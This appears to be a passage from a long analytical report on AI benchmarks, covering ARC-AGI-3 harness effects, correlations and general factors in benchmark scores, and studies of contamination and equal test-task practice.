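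After GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, OpenAI argued in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that ARC Prize's official harness was responsible for the low score. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) explains that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and had the model summarise older material, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, apparently on the public games, and the model produced a sixth as much output.

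ARC Prize now reports results from two harnesses. The standard one lets a model keep only the notes it writes, while the alternative uses the developer's own features for preserving reasoning and summarising. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the alternative. Astra's scores in the standard harness ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on its reasoning setting, but in the alternative it scored at least 96.7% at every setting, even with reasoning turned off.

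*Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) gives the harness too much credit. With ARC Prize's own harness, the best score rose from 7.8% to 62.7% between July and September, and OpenAI's memory features cannot explain that rise. The same kind of features had taken GPT-5.6 Sol to only 38.3%. These features are also general tools for long conversations, with no strategies for these games, and a person playing a game remembers earlier moves without help.

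Astra's play is strong evidence of learning within a game. With the memory features, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need far more exploration than people even when they won. In another harness, where Astra could run code, it built tools for each game as it played. For the game tu93, it wrote a maze solver, added rules for combat, modelled the patrols and checked its predictions against what happened on the screen. But the action count excludes practice before the test, and outsiders cannot find out how much practice Astra had.

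### From one version to the next

Systems that had done well on one version started close to zero on the next. OpenAI's o3 scored about 3% on ARC-AGI-2 when it was released in 2025, a few months after its breakthrough on ARC-AGI-1. The small networks' scores fell just as steeply, from 44% to 7% for Vakde's and from at least 20% to about 4% for CompressARC. In March 2026 The Decoder described ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 as effectively saturated, but no leading model scored more than 0.5% on ARC-AGI-3.

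The low starting scores are partly a product of the design, so they don't by themselves show a failure of transfer. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series* gives the design principle as "Easy for Humans, Hard for AI", so a new version will start with low scores whatever the models have learned from the last one. The drops do show that a system could master the old puzzles and still lack something most people have. Testing whether the old puzzles helped would require training only one of two otherwise identical models on the old version and comparing how quickly both learn the new one.

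The time to a breakthrough has shrunk from five years for ARC-AGI-1 to eleven months for ARC-AGI-2 and just over five months for ARC-AGI-3. Compounding gains would produce this pattern, but so would growing effort. The number of teams rose from 913 in the 2020 contest to 8,466 across the two contests of 2026, and the leading developers spent far more on training in general.

Cost fell quickly within each version and jumped with the next. On ARC-AGI-1 it dropped by a factor of about 390 in a year with no loss of accuracy, largely because newer systems made fewer parallel attempts at each puzzle. On ARC-AGI-2 the best contest score rose from 24% to 91.25% in a year, although entries still had to run offline on limited hardware. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* lists a budget of $50 for contest systems to attempt 120 puzzles, or about 42 cents each. Astra's best run on ARC-AGI-3 cost $18,817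 for 55 games, or about $342 each. ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 per game tried and $5 more per game finished. These figures exclude the cost of training the models and making synthetic puzzles, which is where a developer would spend money to buy skill.

### What Chollet's side concludes, and who disagrees

In March 2026 the ARC Prize team, including Chollet, wrote that machines able to adapt efficiently enough to produce paradigm-shifting innovation were "still well outside our reach". In September Astra surpassed the human baseline for action efficiency, although the games did not test whether it could produce such innovation. ARC Prize called the result a "step-function change" and meaningful progress towards generalisation, in an article that Chollet reviewed before publication. It does not regard Astra as a general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and definite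 goals, unlike most of the real world. ARC-AGI-4, planned for early 2027, is meant to test whether systems can come up with new ideas.

When it launched ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize said that a perfect score would not prove general intelligence, and its stated aim is to measure whatever gap remains. This weakens the possible objection that it changes its standard whenever a system meets it. However, each version can show only that a gap existed when the test was designed, not how long the gap will last. ARC Prize had expected the gap in action efficiency to persist, but it closed within six months.

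Besides complaining about the harness in July, OpenAI was puzzled that a model that had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding problem in mathematics, failed at simple games. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* treated the same contrast as a reason to pay more attention to the games, and called the 7.8% "scandalous". Later results partly support OpenAI's reading, since better memory raised the score a great deal, but GPT-5.6 Sol still fell well short of people after the fix.

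Vakde objects that even ARC-AGI-1 is still unsaturated as a test of learning from little data, if one excludes large language models and systems trained on masses of synthetic puzzles. That standard is closer to Chollet's 2019 definition than the official leaderboards are. By that standard, the best result on ARC-AGI-1 is nearer to Vakde's 44% than to o3's 87.5%.

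## What correlations between benchmark scores show

ARC-AGI is designed to measure learning with a few unusual kinds of task. Some researchers instead look for signs of a general ability in ordinary benchmarks, by comparing many models' scores on many tests. If one ability governs performance, a model that beats its rivals at mathematics should usually beat them at programming and law too. Benchmark scores follow this pattern, but it can also appear without any shared ability, because newer models outscore older ones on almost everything.

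### Correlation, components and factors

A correlation measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. If model $i$ scores $x_i$ on one test and $y_i$ on another, and $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$ are the averages over all models, the correlation is

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})(y_i-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2 \, \sum_i (y_i-\bar{y})^2}}$$

The correlation between scores on two benchmarks is 1 when the scores lie on a rising straight line, −1 when they lie on a falling one, and around 0 when a straight line doesn't help predict one score from the other. A rank correlation applies the same formula to the models' positions (first, second, third) instead of their scores. This suits benchmarks because their scores bunch up near the bottom and top of the scale.

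Twelve tests have 66 pairs, so researchers summarise them. Principal component analysis puts all the tests on the same scale and finds the weighted sum of scores that captures as much as possible of the variation between models. This is the first component. The second captures as much as possible of what is left, and so on. If every pair among $p$ tests has the same positive correlation $r$, the first component amounts to the average score, and its share of the variation is

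$$\frac{1+(p-1)r}{p}$$

If 12 tests all correlate with each other at 0.79, the first principal component explains 81% of the variance. A dominant first component and a high average correlation are therefore almost the same fact and should not count as separate evidence.

Factor analysis adds a hypothesis about where the scores come from. With a single factor, a model's standardised score on test $j$ is

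$$z_j = \lambda_j g + \varepsilon_j$$

Here $g$ is the model's level on the general factor, $\lambda_j$ is the loading, or how strongly test $j$ depends on that factor, and $\varepsilon_j$ is whatever is peculiar to the test, such as its answer format. Two tests with loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 would have a correlation of 0.72. Researchers can add more factors and often decide how many to keep by parallel analysis, in which they keep a factor only if it is larger than the one they would expect from a table of random numbers of the same size.

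These methods come from psychology. In 1904 Charles Spearman observed that people's scores on different mental tests were positively correlated, and proposed that a single "general intelligence", or *g*, explained the correlations. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, notes that the first component typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation in human test scores. The statistical pattern is well established, but psychologists still dispute whether one mental capacity causes it. An alternative theory, from 1916, is that each test draws on a sample of many small mental processes, and scores correlate because these samples overlap, even though no process is general. Language models' scores could correlate for a similar reason if many benchmarks draw on overlapping parts of the models' training data.

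### Epoch AI's general component and "Claudiness"

Epoch AI calculated rank correlations between 17 benchmarks and found a median of 0.73. When it grouped the benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other, the median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different ones. A model's rank on a coding test therefore predicts its rank on a mathematics test nearly as well as its rank on another coding test.

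Such a small gap makes it hard to claim that the abilities are separate. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, explains that two mathematics tests should correlate more with each other than either does with a history or geography quiz. If they do not, the scores are no evidence that a model has mathematical ability distinct from a general ability to do well on benchmarks.

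Epoch AI required only five models in common for each pair of benchmarks, so some of its correlations are based on very few models. Two random rankings of five models have a correlation of 0.7 or more about 12% of the time. The median over many pairs is more reliable than any single correlation, but the pairs share models and benchmarks, so their errors don't cancel out as well as independent errors would.

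Epoch AI ran a separate component analysis on benchmarks from 2023 or later and models with at least eight scores, filling in each missing score from the five most similar models. The first component captured about half the variation and gave every benchmark a positive weight. Filling in scores this way may have made the models look more alike than they are.

The second component was only slightly larger than random data would produce. It gave positive weights to tests of agents operating a computer or doing office work, and negative weights to vision tests and the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. A colleague of the author recognised the pattern as "Claude". The five highest-scoring models on this component were all Claude models, from Claude Sonnet 3.5 to Claude Opus 4, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

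Epoch AI treats this "Claudiness" as weak evidence for the contingent picture, in which developers have to work on each ability separately. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a side effect. But the component would also fit a version of the deep picture in which one ability accounts for most of a model's performance and each company adds small improvements of its own.

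### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*, so models released far apart have often taken few of the same tests. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) puts them on one scale by combining 41 benchmarks. Its method comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, who placed 179 models on a single scale. Each model $m$ has a capability $C_m$, and each benchmark $b$ has a difficulty $D_b$ and a slope $a_b$. The expected score is

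$$\text{score}_{m,b} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a_b(C_m-D_b)}}$$

On a typical benchmark, scores follow an S-curve as model capability increases. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%, and the curve's slope determines how quickly scores rise from there. Fitting these curves to all the known scores gives the models' capabilities and the benchmarks' difficulties together.

An invented example shows how the index compares models that have no test in common. Benchmarks A and B both have a slope of 0.1:

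| Model | Score on A | Score on B | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 27% | not tested | 120 |
| Middle | 73% | 27% | 140 |
| New | not tested | 73% | 160 |

The middle model's scores on both benchmarks allow their difficulty to be compared. By the formula, a score of 73% means that a model is 10 points above a benchmark's difficulty, and 27% means it is 10 points below. The middle model is therefore 10 points above A and 10 points below B, which makes B 20 points harder than A. The old model is 10 points below A and the new one is 10 points above B, so they are 40 points apart. The numbers are arbitrary until two of them are fixed, and Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

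The method assumes a single dimension, so an ECI score cannot show that there is only one. How well the curves fit is a better test, and Epoch AI found that the index's predicted scores closely match the actual ones. In its correlation data, the index has a median rank correlation of 0.90 with individual benchmarks, but the index is built from scores on those benchmarks, and its correlation with one of them is only 0.46.

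Equal distances on the scale need not represent equal gains in ability either. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ, where going from 85 to 100 is not really the same increase in intelligence as going from 115 to 130. A different formula could keep the models in the same order but space them differently.

Whether a single dimension fits the scores also depends on who takes the tests. Most people can solve the puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 but would do little better than guess on graduate science questions. Many language models of 2024 could answer the science questions but did poorly on the puzzles, so no single scale can place both groups correctly on both tests. When one dimension fits a collection of language models well, this may reflect how similarly companies build them as much as the tasks themselves.

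### General intelligence or general achievement

Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, conducted one of the largest early studies of this kind. They started with 3,862 models on a public leaderboard and removed near-duplicates, which left 591. Thousands of the models on such leaderboards are slightly modified copies of one another, so counting them all would greatly overstate the amount of independent evidence. The average correlation between scores on the 12 tests was 0.73.

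Ilić and Gignac had expected the tests to divide, as in a standard theory of human abilities, into reasoning, quantitative knowledge, reading and writing, and knowledge of particular subjects. According to Kearns, they could not fit an acceptable model with those divisions. The model that fit had a general factor, which accounted for about 66% of the variation, and a smaller factor that combined reading and writing with subject knowledge. Larger language models tended to score higher on the general factor.

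Ilić and Gignac ask in their paper's subtitle whether their result indicates artificial general intelligence or achievement. In Krakauer's account, they favoured achievement. The general factor resembled what psychologists call crystallised intelligence, which consists of accumulated knowledge and practised skills. They found little evidence of fluid intelligence, the ability to reason through unfamiliar problems.

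This reading fits Chollet's argument that benchmarks measure acquired skill. If each test measures what a model has already learned, a general factor can show at most that some models have learned more than others across the tested skills, not how efficiently they learned.

Later studies have found a similar factor in newer models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on 10 benchmarks and found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variation in scores. It treats this as evidence of both a general capability and a defect in current testing, since many benchmarks apparently measure the same thing.

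### How release dates create correlations

Benchmark scores can correlate strongly without a shared ability. In an invented example with six models, two companies each release a model every year, and each company specialises in a different test.

| Year | Company | Test A | Test B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First | 10 | 20 |
| 1 | Second | 20 | 10 |
| 2 | First | 50 | 60 |
| 2 | Second | 60 | 50 |
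| 3 | First | 80 | 90 |
| 3 | Second | 90 | 80 |

Across all six models, the correlation between the tests is 0.94, and the first principal component captures 97% of the variation. But within each year the correlation is −1, because the company that is better at one test is always worse at the other. The overall correlation comes entirely from both companies improving on both tests every year, which does not require a shared ability.

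Subtracting each year's average removes the shared trend and leaves every model 5 points above average on one test and 5 points below on the other. A component analysis of these differences again gives a single dimension, which now accounts for 100% of the variation. This dimension measures specialisation, because its weight is positive on one test and negative on the other. A component's share of the variation therefore means little without the signs of its weights.

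Epoch AI warns that its own correlations depend partly on the range of models each benchmark covers. METR Time Horizons covers models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and almost any test would rank models that far apart in the same order. Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, so its ranking is more likely to differ from those of other benchmarks.

Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, measured how much of the general factor tracks release date. The data covered 421 configurations from the July 2026 Artificial Analysis leaderboard, each a model at a particular reasoning setting. Zhu used 12 benchmarks, including four that imitate paid work or agent tasks, such as GDPval, a test of professional tasks. The main analyses used only the 96 configurations with scores on all 12. In that group, the average rank correlation between benchmarks was 0.79,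 and the first principal component captured 79.4% of the variation, close to the share expected if all the benchmarks were equally correlated.

When Zhu fitted three factors, the first accounted for 74.5% of the common variance, the variation that the benchmarks share. A model's release date explained about half of the differences on this factor. Zhu then fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and repeated the analysis using only how far each model was above or below the line. The first factor's share fell to 59.6%.

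The size of that drop is very uncertain. Zhu's 95% interval is −5.3 to +32.7 percentage points, so the data are compatible with no drop or with one twice as large. With only one configuration per underlying model, the factor's share fell by 24.1 points from 90.2%. In both versions, a considerable general factor remained after the adjustment.

No method of adjustment gives a neutral result. If newer models have more of a general ability, removing the effect of release dates removes part of that ability, and Zhu acknowledges that the adjustment takes out real progress. Leaving the trend in makes separate skills look like one if companies just add training for more subjects every year. The adjusted figures are best read as showing how similar models of the same age are in their strengths, and the unadjusted figures as showing how much models have improved together over time.

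### Comparing models of the same period

Comparing models released within a few months of each other largely avoids the trend. Krakauer collected scores for 39 models on 14 benchmarks from 2019 to 2025, mostly from developers' own reports, but more than half of the possible scores were missing. For the 19 models with results on all five main benchmarks, the first component captured 90% of the variation. After Krakauer removed a straight-line trend, it still captured 77%, and every pair of benchmarks remained positively correlated.

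On four of the benchmarks, Krakauer also analysed each period separately:

| Period | Models | Average correlation | First component |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

Within each of the two middle periods, the real models' scores are strongly and positively correlated, and the first component is larger than chance would explain. These results are good evidence that real models differ from the invented ones, and release dates alone cannot account for them.

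Krakauer's main claim is that the general factor rose and then fell. He explains this by saying that all the companies at first followed the same recipe of larger models and more data, then began to specialise in areas such as step-by-step reasoning and code. The figure for the last period, 64%, cannot support that claim because it comes from four models. Krakauer acknowledges this and notes that parallel analysis is impossible with so few. In his simulations with seven models and four benchmarks, purely random scores produce a first component of that size or larger one time in twenty, and they would do so more often with four models.

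The decline from 92% to 80% rests on somewhat more data, but still only eight models for the first figure and seven for the second. It could also be explained by saturation rather than specialisation. By 2024 the leading models were close to the maximum score on several of these benchmarks. As scores bunch together near the top, the real differences between models shrink and random error makes up more of the remaining variation, which lowers the correlations. If saturation caused the drop, the correlations would rise again on harder benchmarks that test the same abilities, which would not happen if the cause were specialisation.

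Krakauer also looked for trade-offs by removing the first component. Seven of the ten pairs of benchmarks then had negative correlations, and the average across all ten was −0.24. Krakauer concludes that, beneath the general factor, abilities trade off against each other. But removing the first component would produce most of this negative correlation even without trade-offs. When all the benchmarks have nearly equal weights, removing it is much like subtracting each model's own average, and a model that is above its own average on some tests must be below it on others. For five equally variable tests, this alone produces an average correlation of −0.25.

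Competition mathematics scores stayed positively correlated with graduate science scores, and school arithmetic scores with programming scores. This suggests that models differ in which skills they are strong at as well as in overall level, though 19 models are too few to map those differences with confidence.

### Adjusting for the size of the model

Models from the same month can still differ enormously in size. Larger models tend to do better on most tests, so size can produce correlations just as release dates do. Because companies seldom publish the size of their leading models, Kearns used 4,395 openly available ones, with results on 19 sets of short puzzles from the benchmark BIG-Bench Hard. The puzzles include detecting sarcasm, reading tables and keeping track of objects as people swap them.

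The average rank correlation between the sets was 0.64. Kearns fitted a curve for how scores on each set rise with model size, and after he removed that effect, the average fell to 0.48. Model size therefore accounts for part of the correlation, but a moderate correlation remains.

Kearns goes further and concludes that the general factor is illusory and stands in for model size. In a conventional factor analysis, one factor explained 72% of the common variance. In Kearns's preferred analysis, which includes size, the two largest factors explained 41% and 36%. But that analysis also transforms the scores to allow for their S-shaped relation to ability, and almost all of the change came from this transformation. When Kearns applied it without including size, the two largest factors explained 41% and 37%.

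A similar transformation in Zhu's data had the opposite effect, raising the first factor's share of the variation from 74.5% to 91.8%. The number of factors also depends heavily on the number of models. Parallel analysis led Kearns to keep five factors with 4,395 models and Zhu to keep one with 96. In a sample as small as Zhu's, a second component had to capture about 13% of all the variation to count, so fairly large separate abilities could go undetected.

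Scores on other tasks also provide information that model size does not. Kearns tried to predict how well the strongest models would do on each set of puzzles. Predictions from size alone had an average squared error of 3.56, compared with 1.47 for predictions from principal components of scores on the other 18 sets. Something besides size makes some models better than others at many puzzles at once. It could be an ability that all the puzzles require, or training data that happened to cover more of them.

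### Predicting one test from the others

Zhu ran a similar test on the four work-like benchmarks. To predict a model's score on each one, Zhu used a single index, the average of the model's scores on the other 11 benchmarks. The index explained 77% of the variation among models not used to fit the prediction. Several factors together explained slightly more, 81%, but only with the simpler statistical methods. The single index predicted better with two more complex methods, which fitted the data worse.

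A buyer who wants to rank current models could therefore rely on a single index for most purposes. The result is weaker evidence of a general ability than it looks. Release timing and model size alone explained 46% of the variation. The 11 benchmarks used for each prediction included the other work-like ones, and Zhu did not test leaving out all four together. The method also needed other models' results on the missing benchmark to learn how its scores relate to the rest. The result shows that models rank in roughly the same order on different well-known tests, which could happen because companies train for all of them.

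Less prominent tests are more revealing, because developers have less reason to train for them. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Gevers and Daelemans (2026) examined whether scores on four widely used tests of common sense predict performance on eight less standard tasks that require similar background knowledge about people, conversations and physical events. One task is to infer what a character with a false belief will think, and another is to identify what a speaker has implied. The study covered 23 open models from six families.

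The common-sense benchmarks predicted performance on few of the tasks. The statistically significant positive correlations were mostly with the false-belief task and one about the physical plausibility of short stories. On average, a model's rank on a benchmark differed from its rank on a task by six places out of 23. Benchmarks of social common sense did not reliably predict performance on social tasks better than on physical ones. After Gevers and Daelemans adjusted for model size, family and performance on unrelated benchmarks, none of the correlations remained significant.

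This is some evidence against a broad ability called common sense, but several features of the study would have weakened the correlations anyway. Some tasks had very few questions, in one case only 31, so the rankings depend heavily on chance. The adjusted analysis estimated many effects from 23 models. The study also measured which answer a model considered most probable, without letting it reason first, and the models were older and smaller than the leading ones. When Gevers and Daelemans predicted the results of model families left out of the fitting, the benchmarks did improve predictions for the false-belief and physical-plausibility tasks. The low correlations on the other tasks may reflect separate skills, noisy tests or both.

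### The deep and contingent pictures

The correlations are hard to reconcile with either extreme view. If a single ability determined every score and the rest were noise, Claude and GPT models would not have lasting differences in their strengths, and Kearns's large sample would not contain several factors. Models from the same period are also too consistently strong or weak across benchmarks for each company to have specialised in a few skills and neglected the others.

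A less extreme version of the contingent picture can explain even the correlations that remain within a period. Suppose two companies release models in the same month, one with twice the other's budget. Both divide their money equally among mathematics, programming, law, chemistry and translation, and training in one subject doesn't improve the others. The richer company's model will be better in all five. Its lead will look like general ability, and adjusting for release date will not remove it. Adjusting for model size will remove it only if the extra money went into a larger model, and not into better data or more training environments.

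A high correlation also does not mean that a model can do a new task. If ten models score between 40% and 90% on familiar benchmarks and between 1% and 5% on an unfamiliar one, in the same order, the rank correlation is 1 even though all ten failed the unfamiliar test. Conversely, training could transfer so well that every model scores between 94% and 96% on the new test. The correlation might then be close to 0, because the remaining differences are mostly chance.

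Correlations between finished models' benchmark scores cannot show whether training in one subject improves performance in others when companies train models on many subjects at once. Researchers can test for this effect by training one of two identical models on mathematics alone and then testing both on law.

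## Whether scores hold up on fresh tests

People without access to a company's training data can still check its models' scores by writing a new test. Some use the original benchmark's method to write new questions of the same kind, while others alter the original questions, for instance by changing the numbers in a mathematics problem. If a model does equally well on the new test, its original score did not depend on the old questions being in its training data.

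A model may score lower on a fresh test because the old answers leaked into its training data, which researchers call contamination, or because the new questions are harder. Practice on a test's format, such as multiple choice, can also raise scores, but it often causes no drop because the fresh test uses the same format and the practice still helps. To detect this effect, researchers have to change the format or give every model the same practice.

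### The rebuilt ImageNet test

ImageNet, the leading benchmark for image recognition in the 2010s, tests whether a program can name the object in a photograph. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues collected 10,000 new photographs from the same website and period as the originals and had online workers check them under much the same instructions. Accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new photographs, a drop equal to about five years of progress. On a rebuilt version of CIFAR-10, a benchmark of tiny images, accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points.

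To find the cause, they divided the change in a model's error rate into three parts:

$$L_S - L_{S'} = (L_S - L_D) + (L_D - L_{D'}) + (L_{D'} - L_{S'})$$

$L_S$ and $L_{S'}$ are the model's error rates on the old and new tests. $L_D$ and $L_{D'}$ are the error rates it would have on an unlimited supply of images like those in each test. The first bracket measures how closely the model is fitted to the particular images in the old test. The second is the difference in difficulty between the two supplies, and the third is error due to chance, which is only about one percentage point in a test of 10,000 images.

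If years of tuning against the same images had caused the drop, newer models should have lost more than older ones. They lost slightly less. On ImageNet, the relation between the two accuracies was roughly

$$\text{acc}_{\text{new}} = 1.11 \times \text{acc}_{\text{old}} - 20.2\%$$

so a gain of 10 points on the old test went with a gain of 11 on the new one. AlexNet, the network that started the boom in 2012, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%, and the best model of 2018 fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. The order of the models hardly changed.

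The drop in scores on new tests is more likely due to harder photographs than to overfitting. When Recht and colleagues built a new test from only the photographs that the most workers had matched to their labels, models scored 2 points higher than on the original test. With less obvious photographs that were still correctly labeled, models scored 12 points lower than on the original. Recht and colleagues acknowledge that overfitting could also have lowered every model's score by the same amount. A comparison between models would not reveal this.

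A rebuilt ImageNet contains the same kind of pictures as the original, so it can't show whether gains carry over to other kinds. Two studies found that they carried over well to other research benchmarks but less reliably to datasets collected for practical purposes. Kornblith, Shlens and Le (2019), in *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, tested 16 networks on 12 other image datasets. After further training on each dataset, the networks' accuracy on it had a correlation of 0.96 with their ImageNet accuracy. Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023) then tried six practical datasets, for tasks such as identifying animals in camera-trap photographs. On several of these, models with higher ImageNet accuracy were not consistently better.

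In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Moritz Hardt of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems describes a more radical test. Researchers built ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web images meant to be as unlike ImageNet as possible in everything but size. They trained the main network designs of the ImageNet era on it from scratch, and the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. This is strong evidence that researchers had found better designs. It is weaker evidence that a trained model's abilities transfer to new data, because each network was trained on the new images.

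### New grade-school mathematics problems

Leaks are a greater concern for language models, because they train on much of the internet. GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems from 2021, was a standard test of their mathematics. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) had people write a new set of 1,205 problems, GSM1k, without help from language models.

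The new problems were written to match GSM8K's in difficulty, with a similar number of steps and answers of similar size. Annotators asked to pick the one new problem out of five succeeded 21.8% of the time, against 20% for guessing. People working for 15 minutes solved an average of 4.36 new problems and 4.07 old ones. Two language models from before GSM8K's release also did about equally well on both sets. Harder questions are therefore unlikely to explain any large drop in scores.

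The worst-affected models scored 8 points lower on the new problems in GSM1k than on GSM8K. Nearly every model in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on the new problems, while the leading GPT, Claude and Gemini models showed little or no drop. Models that were more likely to reproduce the text of GSM8K tended to have larger drops (rank correlation 0.6), which suggests that partial memorisation was one cause. But even the affected models could solve new problems; Phi-2 lost 6 points and still solved more than half of GSM1k.

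The leading models may have avoided a drop because their developers filtered the training data better, or because the models could solve the problems whether or not they had seen them. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the data for its largest model alone.

Altering old questions gave a less favourable result on MATH, a harder benchmark. Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment in which Srivastava and colleagues (2024) turned MATH problems into templates and filled in new numbers. The results suggested substantial contamination even in leading models. Templates can produce unlimited new problems with little effort, but only as small variations on existing ones.

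### Reworded copies

Developers usually remove test questions from training data by searching for long runs of identical words, which misses reworded questions. *Soft contamination* looked for equivalents of test questions in a 1% sample of the pretraining text and all of the later training data for Olmo 3, an open model. It found at least one equivalent for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 76% of a set of programming-contest problems. Many of these equivalents need not come from the benchmark. For example, one MBPP exercise is to flatten a nested list, and programmers often write functions that do this.

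The researchers then trained Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half the questions in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. Its score rose from 66% to about 86% on those questions and by just as much on the other half, which it had not seen. On True Detective, a test from the same domain, its score stayed close to 28%. The model had learned something more general than the answers, but in this case the benefit did not extend beyond MuSR. A fresh set of MuSR questions would have shown no drop, making the gain look broader than it was.

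The exception was training on reworded MBPP exercises, which raised the score on HumanEval, another set of programming exercises, from 55% to 67%. The researchers suggest that this material was varied enough to require some generalisation. Held-out tasks from the same benchmark can therefore rule out memorised answers, but only a different benchmark can show how far an improvement extends.

### Equal practice before the test

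Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, studied practice on a kind of task, as distinct from leaked questions. They regard it as legitimate and probably unavoidable, but argue that it distorts comparisons when some models have had more of it than others. They tested 56 language models and divided them into those trained before and after November 2023. To compare models that had used the same amount of computing power in pretraining, they fitted

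$$A = \alpha \max(0, \log C - c_e) + \theta N + r$$

Here $A$ is accuracy, $C$ is pretraining compute, $c_e$ is the point where scores start to rise, and $r$ is the score from guessing. $N$ is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so $\theta$ is the average lead of the newer models.

They then gave every model the same practice and tested again. For multiple-choice tests this was about 100,000 questions from other benchmarks, and for GSM8K about 600,000 mathematics problems. The differences almost disappeared:

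| Test | Gap between newer and older models | Gap after equal practice |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7.3 points | 0.5 |
| GSM8K | 19.1 points | 0.5 |
| ARC Challenge, as multiple choice | 12.0 points | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag, as multiple choice | 11.4 points | 0.9 |

ARC Challenge is a set of school science questions, unrelated to Chollet's puzzles, and HellaSwag is a test of common sense. Researchers normally score both by calculating which answer the model gives the highest probability, without listing the options. Scored this way, the newer models had no significant lead. The large gaps appeared only when the researchers listed four options and had the model choose one. On MMLU, removing the list of options reduced the newer models' lead to less than a point. The newer models had become better at multiple choice and did not necessarily know more. Leaked answers are a poor explanation for the gaps,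 since they should have helped in either format.

The GSM8K result is harder to interpret because working through 600,000 mathematics problems teaches mathematics as well as the format. The newer models' lead may have reflected real skill that the older models then acquired too. In Chollet's terms, the newer models' developers would have bought that skill earlier. The result does count against compounding on these tasks, because the newer models got no further than the older ones with the same practice. Models with more pretraining compute did stay ahead after the practice, so scale had given them an advantage that task practice could not replace. The fitted curves then explained 99% of the variation on MMLU and 96% on GSM8K.

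*Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (Wang and Heckel, 2026) extends this to models trained for mathematical reasoning. Wang and Heckel prepared each model by reinforcement learning, first on one solved example and then on the benchmark's questions without their answers. In the second stage, they rewarded responses that agreed with the majority of the model's own attempts. In published results, specialised versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B led the original by an average of 27 points, but the lead nearly vanished after this preparation.

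One version, DeepSeek-R1-Distill, was trained on the output of a stronger model and remained ahead, so some training adds more than familiarity with the test. Wang and Heckel also kept half of the questions out of the preparation and found that models did almost as well on that half. This makes overfitting to the practice questions unlikely, but both halves came from a public benchmark, and agreement among a model's own attempts could also bring out answers it had memorised in pretraining.

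### Whether rankings survive

Equal practice also changes how well benchmarks agree. *One Simple Fix That Makes LLM Benchmark Rankings Actually Agree* (2026) reports results for 61 models on 24 benchmarks. Without any preparation, the average agreement was 0.52 on Kendall's τ, so two benchmarks put a pair of models in the same order about 76% of the time. For typical data, this corresponds to an ordinary rank correlation of about 0.7, close to the median Epoch AI found.

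Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, gave all models the same training for each benchmark and found that the rankings then agreed more closely across benchmarks. Some of the earlier disagreement therefore came from uneven preparation. This slightly favours the view that progress on benchmarks reflects general capability, since the models' relative strengths vary less from one benchmark to another than their raw scores suggest.

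Hardt argues that benchmarks contribute to science through their rankings of models, not their scores. In the ImageNet era, a model's accuracy seldom carried over from one dataset to another, but the order of the models usually did. Hardt does not expect this to hold automatically for language models, because nobody outside a company knows how thoroughly it has prepared its model for a test. Adding weak models to a popular collection of tests can also change the order of the leaders, and the more varied the tests are, the more sensitive the composite ranking is to such irrelevant changes.

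AI models can grade other models, but according to Hardt, when the new model is at least as good as its grader, even the best statistical correction saves at most half of the human grading. Hardt now thinks benchmarks are fundamentally broken but not beyond repair, according to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026).

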